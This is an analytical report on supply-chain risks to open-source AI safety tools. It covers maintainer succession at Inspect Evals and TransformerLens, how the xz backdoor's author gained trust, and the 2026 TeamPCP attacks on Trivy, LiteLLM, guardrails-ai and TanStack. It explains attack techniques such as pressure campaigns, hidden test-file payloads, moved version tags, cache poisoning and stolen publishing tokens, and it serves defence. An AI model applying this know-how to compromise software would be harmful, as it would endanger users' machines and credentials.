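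The register's main protection is that each entry points to one fixed commit, so someone who later steals the researcher's account can't change what users get there. But the evaluation may also use files outside the commit, such as a dataset downloaded from an address where the owner can replace the contents. The project requires researchers to fix the versions of these files, and the Inspect Evals security checklist rates a dataset without a fixed version as a medium risk. A fixed version also preserves bugs until someone updates the entry, and anyone who can edit the register can change where its links lead.

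In 2025 Arcadia Impact promoted the collection as an alternative to "unmaintained research code from individual repos". The register brings some of that problem back, though with fixed versions and a few checks. Switching to it was probably the right choice for such a small team, since the alternative was to keep promising reviews the team couldn't pay for. But a listing in the register is much weaker evidence of quality than a place in the old package was.

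The project later decided to take pull requests only from people it has approved in advance, which makes hostile changes less likely but could make successors harder to find. In 52% of the projects that recovered in Avelino and colleagues' study, all the new key developers had contributed before the old ones left. Fisher also started as a volunteer, and someone like him would now need approval before his first pull request.

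### Four maintainers of TransformerLens

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic because he was frustrated by the lack of open-source tools for independent interpretability research. Joseph Bloom maintained it next, and in March 2024 he asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience, to take over. Meyer began part-time in April.

Many contributors had been waiting a long time for a reply. Meyer writes in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he dealt with every open pull request in his first month and merged about 30. He also found that earlier updates had renamed parts of the library, so code written for version 1.0 might not run on version 1.17. He didn't know how many such changes there were and decided finding them all wasn't worth the time. Instead, he called the next release 2.0 and promised that future updates would remove features only when the first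 number in the version changed.

That release also removed a recently added component for sparse autoencoders, and Meyer referred its users to Bloom's SAELens instead. This is the closest that either TransformerLens or Inspect Evals has come to a withdrawal.

The work was funded for short periods at a time. In 2025 Nanda, who had not been involved for a while, suggested that Meyer apply for a grant through Manifund and funded the first two months. The application asked for $10,000 for those two months. A supporter pointed out that more than 500 public repositories depended on the library. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year.

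Jonah Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) writes only that Meyer needed to take a step back, so it isn't clear whether the end of the funding contributed. Larson and Meyer had worked together in Larson's previous job. Larson had followed the plans for version 3.0 since summer 2025, started contributing that autumn, and could still ask Meyer for help while finishing the release.

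Turnover helped the library a lot. Meyer had software engineering experience that researchers often lack, and he cleared the backlog. He also designed most of version 3.0, which Larson completed in April 2026. Earlier versions rebuilt each type of model inside the library, which was slow and could introduce errors. Version 3.0 runs Hugging Face's own code and adds hooks around it, and tests compare its outputs with those of the original models. It supports 48 model architectures, while version 2.0 launched with about two dozen families.

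New maintainers also change things that affect results. Older versions of the library adjusted a model's weights on loading, for example by centring some of them. The new loading method leaves the weights as they are unless the user turns on a compatibility mode, which is partly why the old and new defaults give different activations. Larson described the change in the release announcement, but a researcher could easily miss it.

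SourcePulse's April 2026 listing was two months out of date and named only Meyer as maintainer. TransformerLens now names both Meyer and Larson. Bloom recruited Meyer personally, and Meyer introduced Larson to the project. A personal connection is better evidence of who someone is than a few months of good pull requests from a stranger, but users can't check it, and it limits the choice to people the current maintainer knows.

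### Handing over safely

Larson's months of overlap with Meyer are a good model, because a successor can learn the code while someone is still around to answer questions. A project can also hand over its powers in stages, starting with reviewing, then merging, and finally publishing. This takes time, so it works only if the maintainer starts looking for a successor before burning out. Existing users are sensible candidates. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 people who had taken over abandoned projects, and the most common motive was that they used the software themselves.

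Projects need a separate plan for handing over access. Of the 27 people who answered the survey's question about barriers, five had struggled to get access to the main repository, in some cases because the old maintainers were gone. Only an owner can add people to a PyPI project, so the last owner has to add a successor before leaving. After the handover, somebody should remove the departing maintainer's roles on GitHub, PyPI and Hugging Face, and revoke any tokens that person created or could have copied.

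A project that publishes through a registered build pipeline has fewer secrets to pass on. Some registries also let the project reject anything uploaded with a personal token, so forgotten tokens can't be used to upload. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) lists npm and crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, as offering this option. Of 26 sampled Rust packages with a registered pipeline, 18 had turned it on. The paper does not list PyPI, so maintainers of Python safety tools should assume they must find and revoke old tokens themselves.

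If a maintainer disappears without arranging a handover, the outcome depends on the registry. *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations* (2020) describes the rules at CPAN, the registry for the Perl language. Its administrators can give a package to a volunteer who has tried to reach the old maintainer and publicly advertised the plan to take over. Some other registries make the author's name part of the package's name, so a successor without the author's permission has to publish under a new name, and every user has to switch. Volunteer organisations such as Jazzband avoid part of the problem by having a group control each project.

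Users also need to be told about the change, because an ordinary update can bring in code from a new owner without their noticing. An announcement should name the new maintainers, the people who can now publish, and any defaults that will affect results. If nobody suitable is available, announcing that the project has ended is safer than giving it to a stranger. According to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software*, most npm projects that depend on an abandoned package never remove it, but they are more likely to remove it if its maintainers announce that they have stopped.

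## How the xz attacker became a maintainer

In March 2024, a database engineer found a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of a computer, in the file-compression program xz. One of the project's own maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan, had put it there without stealing anyone's account. Jia Tan had done useful work for the project for two years, and its overstretched original maintainer had gradually handed over control.

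### Patches, complaints and a handover

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008. He was still maintaining the program, unpaid, when Jia Tan sent a first patch on 29 October 2021, which only added a settings file for text editors. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox (2024) uses public emails and code changes to reconstruct what followed. The early patches look harmless even in hindsight, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

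That April, someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that another of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had accepted four. In May a second stranger, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar then wrote that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and asked why he didn't pass the project on. By 29 June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

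Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities created to push Collin into sharing control. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved never appeared elsewhere online, even in data breaches. But Przymus and Durieux (2025) studied the project's emails and GitHub activity in *Wolves in the Repository* and found no direct link between Jia Tan and the other accounts. The pressure may have hurried Collin's decision more than it caused it, since he was considering a bigger role for Jia Tan before the harshest emails arrived.

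Jia Tan's access then grew in stages:

| Date | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Membership of the project's GitHub organisation |
| November 2022 | Access to incoming bug reports, shared with Collin |
| By December 2022 | Permission to merge code |
| March 2023 | First release published; alerts from Google's bug-finding service |
| January 2024 | Control of the project's web page |

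According to Collin's statement on the Tukaani website, he never gave Jia Tan access to the project's original website and code server. But by then the main repository had moved to GitHub.

Jia Tan earned much of this trust through routine work. Przymus and Durieux found that this work involved more documentation and translation than program code. Jia Tan also answered users' questions and announced releases. After the attack, Collin reviewed each contribution and judged most of them sound. Only eight commits were malicious, all from 2024. Closer review of Jia Tan's earlier work on xz would therefore probably not have exposed the plan.

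### Why reviewers missed the backdoor

In June 2023, a contributor called Hans Jansen proposed a speed improvement that let xz choose between versions of a function as a program started. Collin merged the patches. The backdoor later relied on this feature to run early enough to replace part of another program. Przymus and Durieux consider it unclear whether Jansen was part of the attack. But someone used the account again in March 2024 to urge Debian Linux to adopt the backdoored release, which makes an innocent explanation hard to believe.

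Jia Tan added the backdoor itself on 23 February 2024, disguised as test files. A compression program needs sample files, including damaged ones, to check that it handles them correctly. These files are binary, so a reviewer can't read them as text. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project's documentation had explained that people had made many of its test files by hand and that no better source existed. Jia Tan didn't write a new test to go with the files, but this was less odd than it sounds because, as Collin points out, an existing script automatically tries to decompress every file in the folder.

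The files did nothing on their own because the instructions for extracting the backdoor were only in the release archive, a bundle of source code that Jia Tan prepared and uploaded with version 5.6.0 the next day. Many Linux distributions, the projects that package software for Linux users, build programs from these archives rather than the public repository. Archives often contain extra files that developers generate with standard tools, so packagers expect them to differ from the repository. Jia Tan had altered one of these files.

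In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a Debian developer concludes that even a diligent packager could not reasonably have found the malicious change. To show how much a packager would have had to check, the developer uses version 5.8.1, a later, clean release in which one generated script alone adds 26,434 lines that are not in the repository. The one visible oddity was a version number of 30 in a file that had version numbers such as 3 or 5 in other packages.

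### Five weeks in circulation

The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that lets people log in to a server remotely. Sshd does not use xz itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to communicate with systemd, which starts and stops programs on Linux. This modification caused sshd to load xz's code. On an affected server, someone with the attacker's private key could run any command without logging in.

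On 29 February, a developer proposed a change to systemd that would have cut this connection. Within days, users of Red Hat's distributions began seeing memory errors caused by the backdoor. Jia Tan blamed something else and published a false fix, then released version 5.6.1 with a revised backdoor on 9 March. Jansen and other unknown accounts pressed Debian to upgrade, and it did so on 27 March.

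The next day, less than five weeks after the first malicious release, Andres Freund privately warned Debian and other distributions. Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, had noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power. In his public disclosure on 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. He also wrote that he was not a security researcher.

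*Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, an entry in the industry foundation CNCF's catalogue of attacks, lists Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch Linux among the distributions that shipped the compromised package. Some of their users were not exposed to the login attack. Arch does not connect sshd to xz, for example, and the backdoor installed itself only when someone built a Debian- or Red Hat-style package for a common type of processor. In Debian and Fedora, the compromised versions had reached only testing and pre-release editions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

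The attack could have spread much further. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages relied on xz, though this is not the number of machines compromised.

The attacker's identity is unknown. Fortune (2024) called the attack probably state-sponsored, which would fit the patience and resources it required but is still a guess. The project's own list of authors, copied on FreeBSD's code-review site, names Jia Tan and "the team behind him" as responsible. Some people looked for clues in the commits' time zones. Collin gives ordinary explanations for the time zones, such as the two maintainers agreeing to record one's change under the other's name.

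### What each safeguard would have changed

A second reviewer might have asked why the test files went straight into the repository without a pull request. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) reports that Jia Tan also merged 24 pull requests that nobody else had reviewed. Requiring another person's approval would have stopped this, but the approver could still have missed the malicious code. In late February 2024, Jia Tan disabled a check for a Linux security feature by adding a stray full stop. The commit lists Collin as the person who accepted it. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the full stop, and Collin later found no sign that anyone had forged his name on commits. Reviewing the repository would not have revealed the altered build file, which was only in the archive. An attacker with several false identities could also have provided the second approval.

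Reproducible builds let anyone build the same source twice and get exactly the same file. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) points out that this doesn't help if both builds start from a compromised archive. The useful comparison is between a build from the archive and one from the repository. Malka made this comparison on the Linux distribution NixOS in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (2025). At first the two results were identical, because the backdoor did not activate on NixOS. When Malka imitated a Red Hat build, the version from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger.

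Of the four safeguards, only this comparison would have directly revealed the backdoor, provided someone had run it on a targeted system. It might not stop an attacker who expected it. In Debian's *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), one developer argues that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the missing instructions there. Another replies that more developers build and test the repository version, so they might have noticed. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on and found that only 10 used the archive a code-hosting site generated directly from the repository.

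Paying Collin would have made the pressure campaign less effective, because he could have spent more time on reviews and might have needed less help. Lins and colleagues add that financially secure maintainers are more expensive to bribe. But money alone would not have kept Jia Tan out, because a project that could afford a second developer might well have hired its most helpful volunteer. Security standards have largely ignored support for maintainers. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) compared 106 reports on xz and two other incidents with ten security frameworks, and found that none of the frameworks listed sustaining open-source projects as a recommended task.

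An identity check before promotion would have forced Jia Tan to show documents or meet someone. Debian already requires new package maintainers to meet existing ones, who check their identity papers. Lins and colleagues suggest that other projects could use the European Union's digital identity system. Identity checks would probably stop casual impostors and would give investigators a name to start from. But attackers can steal an identity or pay its owner to lend it, and a government could presumably issue a convincing false one. Checks can also endanger honest people who work on privacy software that their governments dislike. A person's confirmed name, nationality or employer does not show what they intend.

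### Similar approaches to other projects

*Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024), published on 15 April 2024, warns that xz might not be an isolated case. It describes a series of similar emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects. The senders used different names but overlapping email addresses. They asked the foundation to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" in a popular project and to make them maintainers, although they had contributed little. The foundation refused. It noticed a similar pattern at two JavaScript projects that it did not host, and alerted their leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

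The foundations didn't name the projects or show that the senders planned an attack. The senders were also much cruder than Jia Tan, demanding trust without first doing years of useful work. The warning is therefore good evidence that strangers use false urgency to seek control of projects, but weaker evidence of another operation like xz.

Ginn and Arasaratnam advise maintainers to watch for unknown people endorsing each other, binary files in proposed changes, and requests that create guilt or urgency. They also recommend limits on who can publish and a second review of all changes, even a maintainer's own. They admit these precautions won't stop a persistent attacker, and they see good support for maintainers as the main deterrent.

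### Searching contribution data

Nealon, then a student at the SANS Technology Institute, tested whether public data could expose someone like Jia Tan. The study covered xz and 19 other projects connected to systemd. Nealon loaded their commits, pull requests and reviews into a database that records the links between people and projects, then searched for two patterns.

The first search looked for people who had merged their own pull requests without review soon after joining a project. Of 1,996 people who had opened a pull request, 40 had merged at least one of their own without review. Nealon removed those who had contributed for at least two years before doing so or whose first commit was more than four years old, along with a few irrelevant cases, which left four people. The second search looked for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits while being active for less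 than 20% of its history. It used the same four-year limit and also returned four people.

Jia Tan (username JiaT75) and one legitimate maintainer appeared in both lists. A dash in the table means the search did not flag the person.

| Account | Project | Time to first unreviewed self-merge | Share of commits / share of history | What Nealon found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiaT75 | xz | 10 months | 17.4% / 12.5% | The attacker |
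| Contributor A | PCRE2 | 2 months | 6.9% / 4.7% | New lead maintainer who had met the previous one |
| Contributor B | PCRE2 | 7 months | – | Had contributed before the project moved to GitHub |
| Contributor C | audit-userspace | 20 months | – | Same company email domain as the maintainer |
| Contributor D | p11-kit | – | 7.2% / 16.7% | Listed maintainer with a company email address |
| Contributor E | shadow | – | 18.4% / 18.3% | Listed maintainer and long-term contributor |

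Nealon considers both searches viable as early warnings. They produce a short list, and the first could have flagged Jia Tan in December 2022, 14 months before the backdoor. But Nealon chose the patterns by studying Jia Tan, so finding the same account was not an independent test. The searches found no new attackers, and one known case is too few to estimate how many others they would miss. To avoid being flagged, an attacker who knew the rules could also ask an accomplice to approve each change.

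Contributor A looked more suspicious than Jia Tan in the first search, having merged 43 unreviewed pull requests and started after only two months. A meeting with the previous maintainer and a listing on an employer's website, neither of which was in the contribution data, cleared this person. Searches like these can help a project decide whom to ask about, but someone still has to make those inquiries. Nealon warns against assuming bad intent, since honest contributors may use aliases or have little other presence online.

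Activity in one project may also give an incomplete picture of a contributor. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) credits Jia Tan with more than 500 patches across several GitHub projects. One of these, from 2021, replaced a function in another library with a less secure one. Lins and colleagues could not tell whether it was connected to the backdoor.

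### How safety tools compare with xz

Many AI safety tools have teams almost as small as the one behind xz, and some would stall if a few people left. Some teams have also said publicly that they were short of time or money, as Collin did. An attacker could have seen from the Inspect Evals team's 2025 appeal for donations that the project would welcome free help. The project later switched to pre-approved contributors, which makes Jia Tan's first step harder to repeat there.

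Safety tools also depend on files that reviewers cannot easily read, such as a safety classifier's weights. The hidden files in xz needed separate instructions to extract them, but an attacker could change a classifier's outputs by replacing its weights alone. Datasets are easier to read, but few reviewers would check thousands of answers for a handful of wrong ones. A PyPI package, like the xz archive, can also differ from its public repository.

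Safety tools such as Inspect change much faster than xz did. Rapid changes can break a backdoor that depends on details of the code, as the proposed change to systemd threatened to do. They also give reviewers less time and allow newcomers to gain power sooner. Jonah Larson took over TransformerLens faster than Jia Tan gained control of xz. Larson already knew the outgoing maintainer, but Nealon's first search would flag anyone with such a short history who merged their own unreviewed changes. In a field this young, the search might flag many legitimate maintainers.

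A backdoor in xz could eventually have reached servers all over the world, whereas one in a safety tool would reach fewer machines, mainly at AI companies, government institutes and research groups. That makes safety tools less useful for a broad attack but attractive to someone who wants access to those organisations. Their users are also less protected by the delay between a release and its installation. Debian and Fedora were still testing the bad versions of xz when Freund found the backdoor, but pip normally installs a new release of a Python tool as soon as it is available.

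Building trust has probably become easier too. Przymus and Durieux warned in 2025 that attackers could use language models to generate believable contributions. Coding agents can now do much of the routine work that earned Jia Tan a place in the project, and one group could use them to run several fake contributors at once. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the software that made them, so that people don't earn trust for work they didn't do. This would work only if contributors admitted to using such software.

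None of these studies of xz documents a comparable infiltration of an AI safety tool, but none included a search for one. Nealon studied Linux system software, and the foundations' warning concerned JavaScript projects, so the absence of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The developer who audited xz for Debian thinks the backdoor would most likely have stayed hidden for months or years without the half-second delay.

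## Stolen credentials, malicious releases and the checks meant to stop them

Jia Tan spent two years earning the right to publish xz, but stealing an access token from someone who already has publishing rights is much quicker. In spring 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP broke into a series of software projects this way, often using credentials from one victim to reach the next. In May the campaign reached guardrails-ai, the PyPI package of the Guardrails AI framework.

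### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces how an attack on Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known security problems, led to malicious releases of LiteLLM five days later. The attackers exploited a different relationship of trust at each step. Many projects run Trivy automatically in their build pipelines. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call models from many companies in the same way, so machines that run it often hold access tokens for several of those companies.

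| Date in 2026 | Trust that failed | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | Trivy's pipeline gave outside pull requests too much access | Stole an access token |
| 19 March | Other projects relied on Trivy's version labels | Pointed the labels at malicious code |
| By 24 March | LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy alongside its publishing tokens | Copied the tokens |
| 24 March | PyPI accepted uploads from anyone with LiteLLM's token | Published two malicious versions |
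| 24 March | Users' installers took the newest version | Collected credentials from users' machines |

Akamai, an internet security company, relays a report that the group stole the first token through a type of automated trigger that gives extra privileges to jobs started by a stranger's pull request. PyPI calls this type of trigger dangerous.

Anyone with write access to a GitHub repository can move a tag, the label that marks a version, to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on Trivy's GitHub component, so a project that had chosen an old version could still receive the malicious code. They also released a malicious version of the scanner itself. The altered component searched the build machine's memory and files for credentials, then sent them to a web address that matched that of Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, except for two swapped letters. If that failed,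 it could post the stolen data in a public repository under the victim's name.

Over the next four days, the group published malicious updates to 47 JavaScript packages and also compromised tools from Checkmarx, another security company. Security scanners are useful targets because developers tend to run them everywhere and rarely suspect them.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three weaknesses in LiteLLM's pipeline. Every job ran in one shared environment on CircleCI, a commercial build service. That environment contained long-lived tokens for publishing to PyPI and elsewhere. The scanning job fetched Trivy without specifying a version, so it ran the malicious one. Trivy didn't need a publishing token to scan the code. Running scanning and publishing in separate environments would have protected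 the tokens even if some other scanning tool had been malicious.

Both malicious versions of LiteLLM collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and server login keys. They also installed a program that regularly checked for further code from the attackers to run. Version 1.82.7 ran the malicious code only when someone used LiteLLM's proxy server component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so an evaluation that never called LiteLLM could have triggered the malicious code just by using the same Python installation.

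The AI company FutureSearch first reported the attack to PyPI. According to the security company Trend Micro, people noticed the attack because a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself until the machine crashed. The xz attack was also exposed by a mistake that affected users, in that case by slowing their logins.

### Disagreements about the LiteLLM attack

Accounts of how long the malicious versions were available range from 40 minutes to more than five hours. LiteLLM's maintainers say the first upload was at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI quarantined the package, blocking downloads, about 40 minutes later. HeroDevs, a software support company, gives about two hours, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes.

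PyPI's figure is the most convincing, partly because PyPI imposed the quarantine. If the maintainers were right, the quarantine would already have been in place when PyPI received the first report, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. The download count also fits the longer period better. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or 68,000 in 40 minutes across all versions, but the malicious versions alone were downloaded more than 119,000 times. Over two and a half hours, the normal rate would give roughly 258,000 installs, and PyPI infers that 40% to 50% of them simply fetched the newest version.

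LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the longest estimate. It warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, although it also repeats the 40-minute figure. The maintainers and PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00. This period is probably longer than the real exposure, but it is safer to use when deciding whose credentials to replace.

Sources also differ on how the attackers got in. HeroDevs writes that they took over a maintainer's PyPI account, and LiteLLM's notice mentions this as a possibility. Dholakia and Jaff instead blame publishing credentials stolen from the pipeline, and PyPI mentions an exposed API token. The token explanation is more specific and fits the rest of the campaign. It could also explain why some sources describe an account takeover, because an upload made with a stolen token appears to come from the account that owns the token.

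But the attackers may have had more than the PyPI token. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the owner's GitHub account closed the public report of the attack as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the author's accounts. Dholakia and Jaff write that they replaced the maintainers' accounts as a precaution, and that nobody had added malicious code to the main repository. They also replaced the project's GitHub keys, so the attackers may have found one in the same pipeline. Removing permanent PyPI tokens does little against someone who can still rewrite the publishing instructions on GitHub.

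At least one major safety tool, Guardrails AI, depends on LiteLLM. At one point its settings accepted only versions below 1.82.6, which excluded both malicious releases, but it isn't clear whether that limit was in place on 24 March. None of these accounts lists the safety tools that were exposed, so we don't know whether the other 13 tools in the earlier table were affected. A tool's own list of dependencies would not fully answer this, because LiteLLM warned that people could have received the package indirectly, for instance through a framework for building AI agents. A user would need to check everything installed on the machine that day.

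### The malicious guardrails-ai release

At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai on PyPI. Outside security researchers identified it within about two hours, according to *CVE-2026-45758 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* summarises Guardrails AI's own security advisory, which traces the attack to an employee's stolen GitHub personal access token. The attacker used the token to start automated jobs in several of the company's repositories. Those jobs exposed deployment secrets, which the attacker used to publish the malicious package. Gurucul does not explain how the attacker got the token.

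Anyone who could start the right job on GitHub could get the secrets needed to publish on PyPI, so keeping publishing separate from merging didn't help. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) found that the attacker didn't change the code on GitHub or run the normal release job, so a maintainer who reviewed every pull request would have seen nothing wrong.

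SafeDep recovered a copy of the malicious package and compared it with version 0.10.0. The attacker had added 15 lines to the file that Python runs when a program imports guardrails-ai, and had changed nothing else. On Linux, these lines downloaded and ran a second program, whose filename began with "transformers", the name of Hugging Face's popular library. Because the code ran on import, a security scanner that only installed the package in an isolated environment would have missed it. The attacker could replace the second program at any time without publishing another version of guardrails-ai.

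SafeDep couldn't obtain the second program before its address stopped working. In OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, Google's open-source security team attributes the release to TeamPCP and describes malware that steals credentials, tries to stay on the machine and spreads to every package it can publish.

The project told users to return to version 0.10.0 and later released a clean version, 0.10.2. Its advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-XMPW-2VMM-P4P6* (2026), also said that the company would cancel every API key for its hub of validators and for Snowglobe, another of its services, on the afternoon of 13 May. It advised anyone who had installed the bad version to replace all credentials on the machine and check their GitHub account for unfamiliar repositories and automated jobs.

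Two parts of the advisory could falsely reassure users. It describes those affected as people who installed the package on 11 May, but 6 p.m. that day on the Pacific coast was already 2 a.m. on 12 May in London. A British user checking installation records by local date could wrongly conclude that they were safe. The company also reports seeing no requests from the malicious version to its own systems and no evidence of data leaving through them. But the added code contacted the attacker's server, so theft from a user's machine would not necessarily appear in the company's logs.

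This is direct evidence that someone has compromised an AI safety tool and used it to attack its users. The attacker did not change the framework's own checks, so the attack is not evidence that safety results were altered.

### Valid attestations on malicious TanStack packages

Guardrails-ai was a small part of that day's attack. SafeDep counted more than 170 affected packages on npm and two on PyPI, with 404 malicious versions in total. TanStack, a group of open-source libraries for building web applications, accounted for 84 of those versions. It already used npm's form of Trusted Publishing, so its pipeline had no permanent publishing token for the attackers to steal.

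On the day of the attack, TanStack's Tanner Linsley published a detailed account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. At about 10:49 UTC, a stranger opened a pull request described as simplifying part of the build. TanStack automatically ran a job to measure how the change affected the size of its packages. The job used the same dangerous trigger that Trivy had used. Whoever wrote it had tried to restrict it to reading the repository, but it could still write to the project's cache, a store of downloaded components that later jobs reuse.

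The attacker's code filled the cache with malicious components and labelled them so that the release job would find them. The attacker then removed all changes from the pull request, so that it looked empty, and closed it. No maintainer had approved or merged anything.

Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless fix. The merge started the release job, which loaded the malicious components from the cache. They searched the machine's memory for the short-lived proof of identity that GitHub creates for Trusted Publishing, and used it to publish directly to npm. The job's tests failed, so its real publishing step never ran. A second merge started another release job, and the same thing happened.

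According to *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, by the security company CybelAngel, the malicious packages were the first documented on npm to carry valid provenance attestations. Linsley's account doesn't mention whether the attestations were valid, but it confirms that the uploads came from TanStack's real release job under its registered identity, which would have made the attestations valid. The project's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), adds that the attackers hadn't modified the job's instructions.

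The SLSA framework grades how well a build platform protects its attestations. According to SLSA (2026), npm's attestations meet Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated statements about where a package came from. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing each other and to keep the signing credentials away from the code it is building. The TanStack attackers exploited this difference by using one job's cache to reach another job's identity.

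An attestation that named TanStack's repository and release job would therefore have been accurate. Attestations don't record intentions, so it wouldn't have shown that TanStack's maintainers had chosen to release this code, though users might easily have read it that way. Level 3 protections would probably have stopped this attack, though not a malicious maintainer like Jia Tan.

An outside researcher publicly reported the packages at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first upload. Linsley admits to some luck, because the malicious code drew attention by breaking the tests. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

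TanStack then rebuilt the vulnerable job and emptied its caches. Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that TanStack also considered accepting pull requests by invitation only, as Inspect Evals now does. That would have blocked this attacker's first step. Running strangers' code without access to the release job's cache would have blocked it too, while leaving the project open to newcomers.

### What release controls can and cannot prove

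Two-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key. This is good evidence that the person logging in hasn't just guessed or bought a password. PyPI has required it for publishing since the start of 2024, and recommends physical keys because they are harder to defeat with a fake login page. But an automated job can't enter a code from a phone, so uploads with an access token don't require a second factor each time. If PyPI's account of the LiteLLM attack is right, the attackers never had to log in. PyPI also advises maintainers to use two-factor login on their GitHub and email accounts, since these can also give an attacker a way to publish a release.

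Trusted Publishing removes the need for permanent tokens, which two-factor login doesn't protect. With it, a malicious scanner like the one in LiteLLM's pipeline would have found no PyPI token to save for later use. But LiteLLM couldn't simply have turned it on, because its build service, CircleCI, was not among the four that PyPI listed as supported. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after the attack, as did the maintainers of telnyx, a phone-services package that TeamPCP compromised on 27 March.

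A short-lived token proves that a request came from a registered pipeline, but not that the intended part of the pipeline made it. PyPI (2025) had warned months earlier that attackers could still steal these tokens, and the TanStack malware needed only seconds to use one. Linsley also points out that npm's system had no review of individual releases, so any code in the release job could publish. PyPI lets projects require a person's approval before publishing, which would help against a release at an unexpected time. However, an approver at TanStack would probably have seen a routine request to publish a harmless fix.

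The best complement is to isolate publishing from every other job. LiteLLM's maintainers planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments. Under that plan, a malicious scanner could still give a false report or steal whatever was in its own environment, but it couldn't reach the publishing credentials.

Provenance attestations might have been more useful against the guardrails-ai attack than they were for TanStack's users. If guardrails-ai had always published with attestations from the same job, a release without one would have looked suspicious to anyone who checked before importing it. LiteLLM now also signs its Docker images (ready-to-run copies of its software). A signature shows that someone with the project's key approved that exact file. This helps only if the user has the right key, so LiteLLM recommends fetching it from a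 fixed commit, which an attacker cannot move the way TeamPCP moved Trivy's tags.

Reproducible builds instead test whether a package comes from the published source. After the attack, LiteLLM's maintainers compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the matching commits on GitHub and reported that all of them matched. This check is less strict than rebuilding a package and getting an identical file, but it would have exposed the 15 extra lines in guardrails-ai 0.10.1. An independent rebuild of the TanStack packages should also have revealed the added files, provided it didn't use the poisoned cache. Neither method detects malicious code that is already in the source, or in a dependency fetched from the same place for both sides of the comparison.

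Version pinning means telling an installer to use one particular version. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected by the attack because its maintainers had pinned its dependencies. A full lock file also stores a hash, a short fingerprint of each package, so the installer can detect a substituted file, which it can't do from version numbers alone. Pinning a GitHub component to a commit hash is similarly safer than pinning it to a tag, because the hash always refers to the same code and a tag can be moved.

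A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since someone pinned it. If the pinned version was malicious, installing from the lock file will reinstall it. Pinning can also block security fixes. Guardrails AI's limit on LiteLLM versions kept out fixes for seven known vulnerabilities, so maintainers need to revisit such limits.

Delaying upgrades gives researchers and PyPI time to find and remove malware before users install it. A user can, for example, tell the installer to ignore anything published in the last three days. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after about two and a half hours and telnyx after less than four. Researchers found the malicious guardrails-ai in about two hours and the TanStack packages in half an hour. A three-day delay would have protected users from all four, but not from the xz backdoor, which stayed hidden for almost five weeks.

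Waiting three days to install a new release helps only if someone else finds the problem in that time. If everyone waited, fewer users would notice a crash, though researchers would still scan new uploads. In these cases, people often discovered the malware because it behaved conspicuously. A small change to a harness's scoring might not crash anything or contact a suspicious address, so a short delay would protect much less against it.

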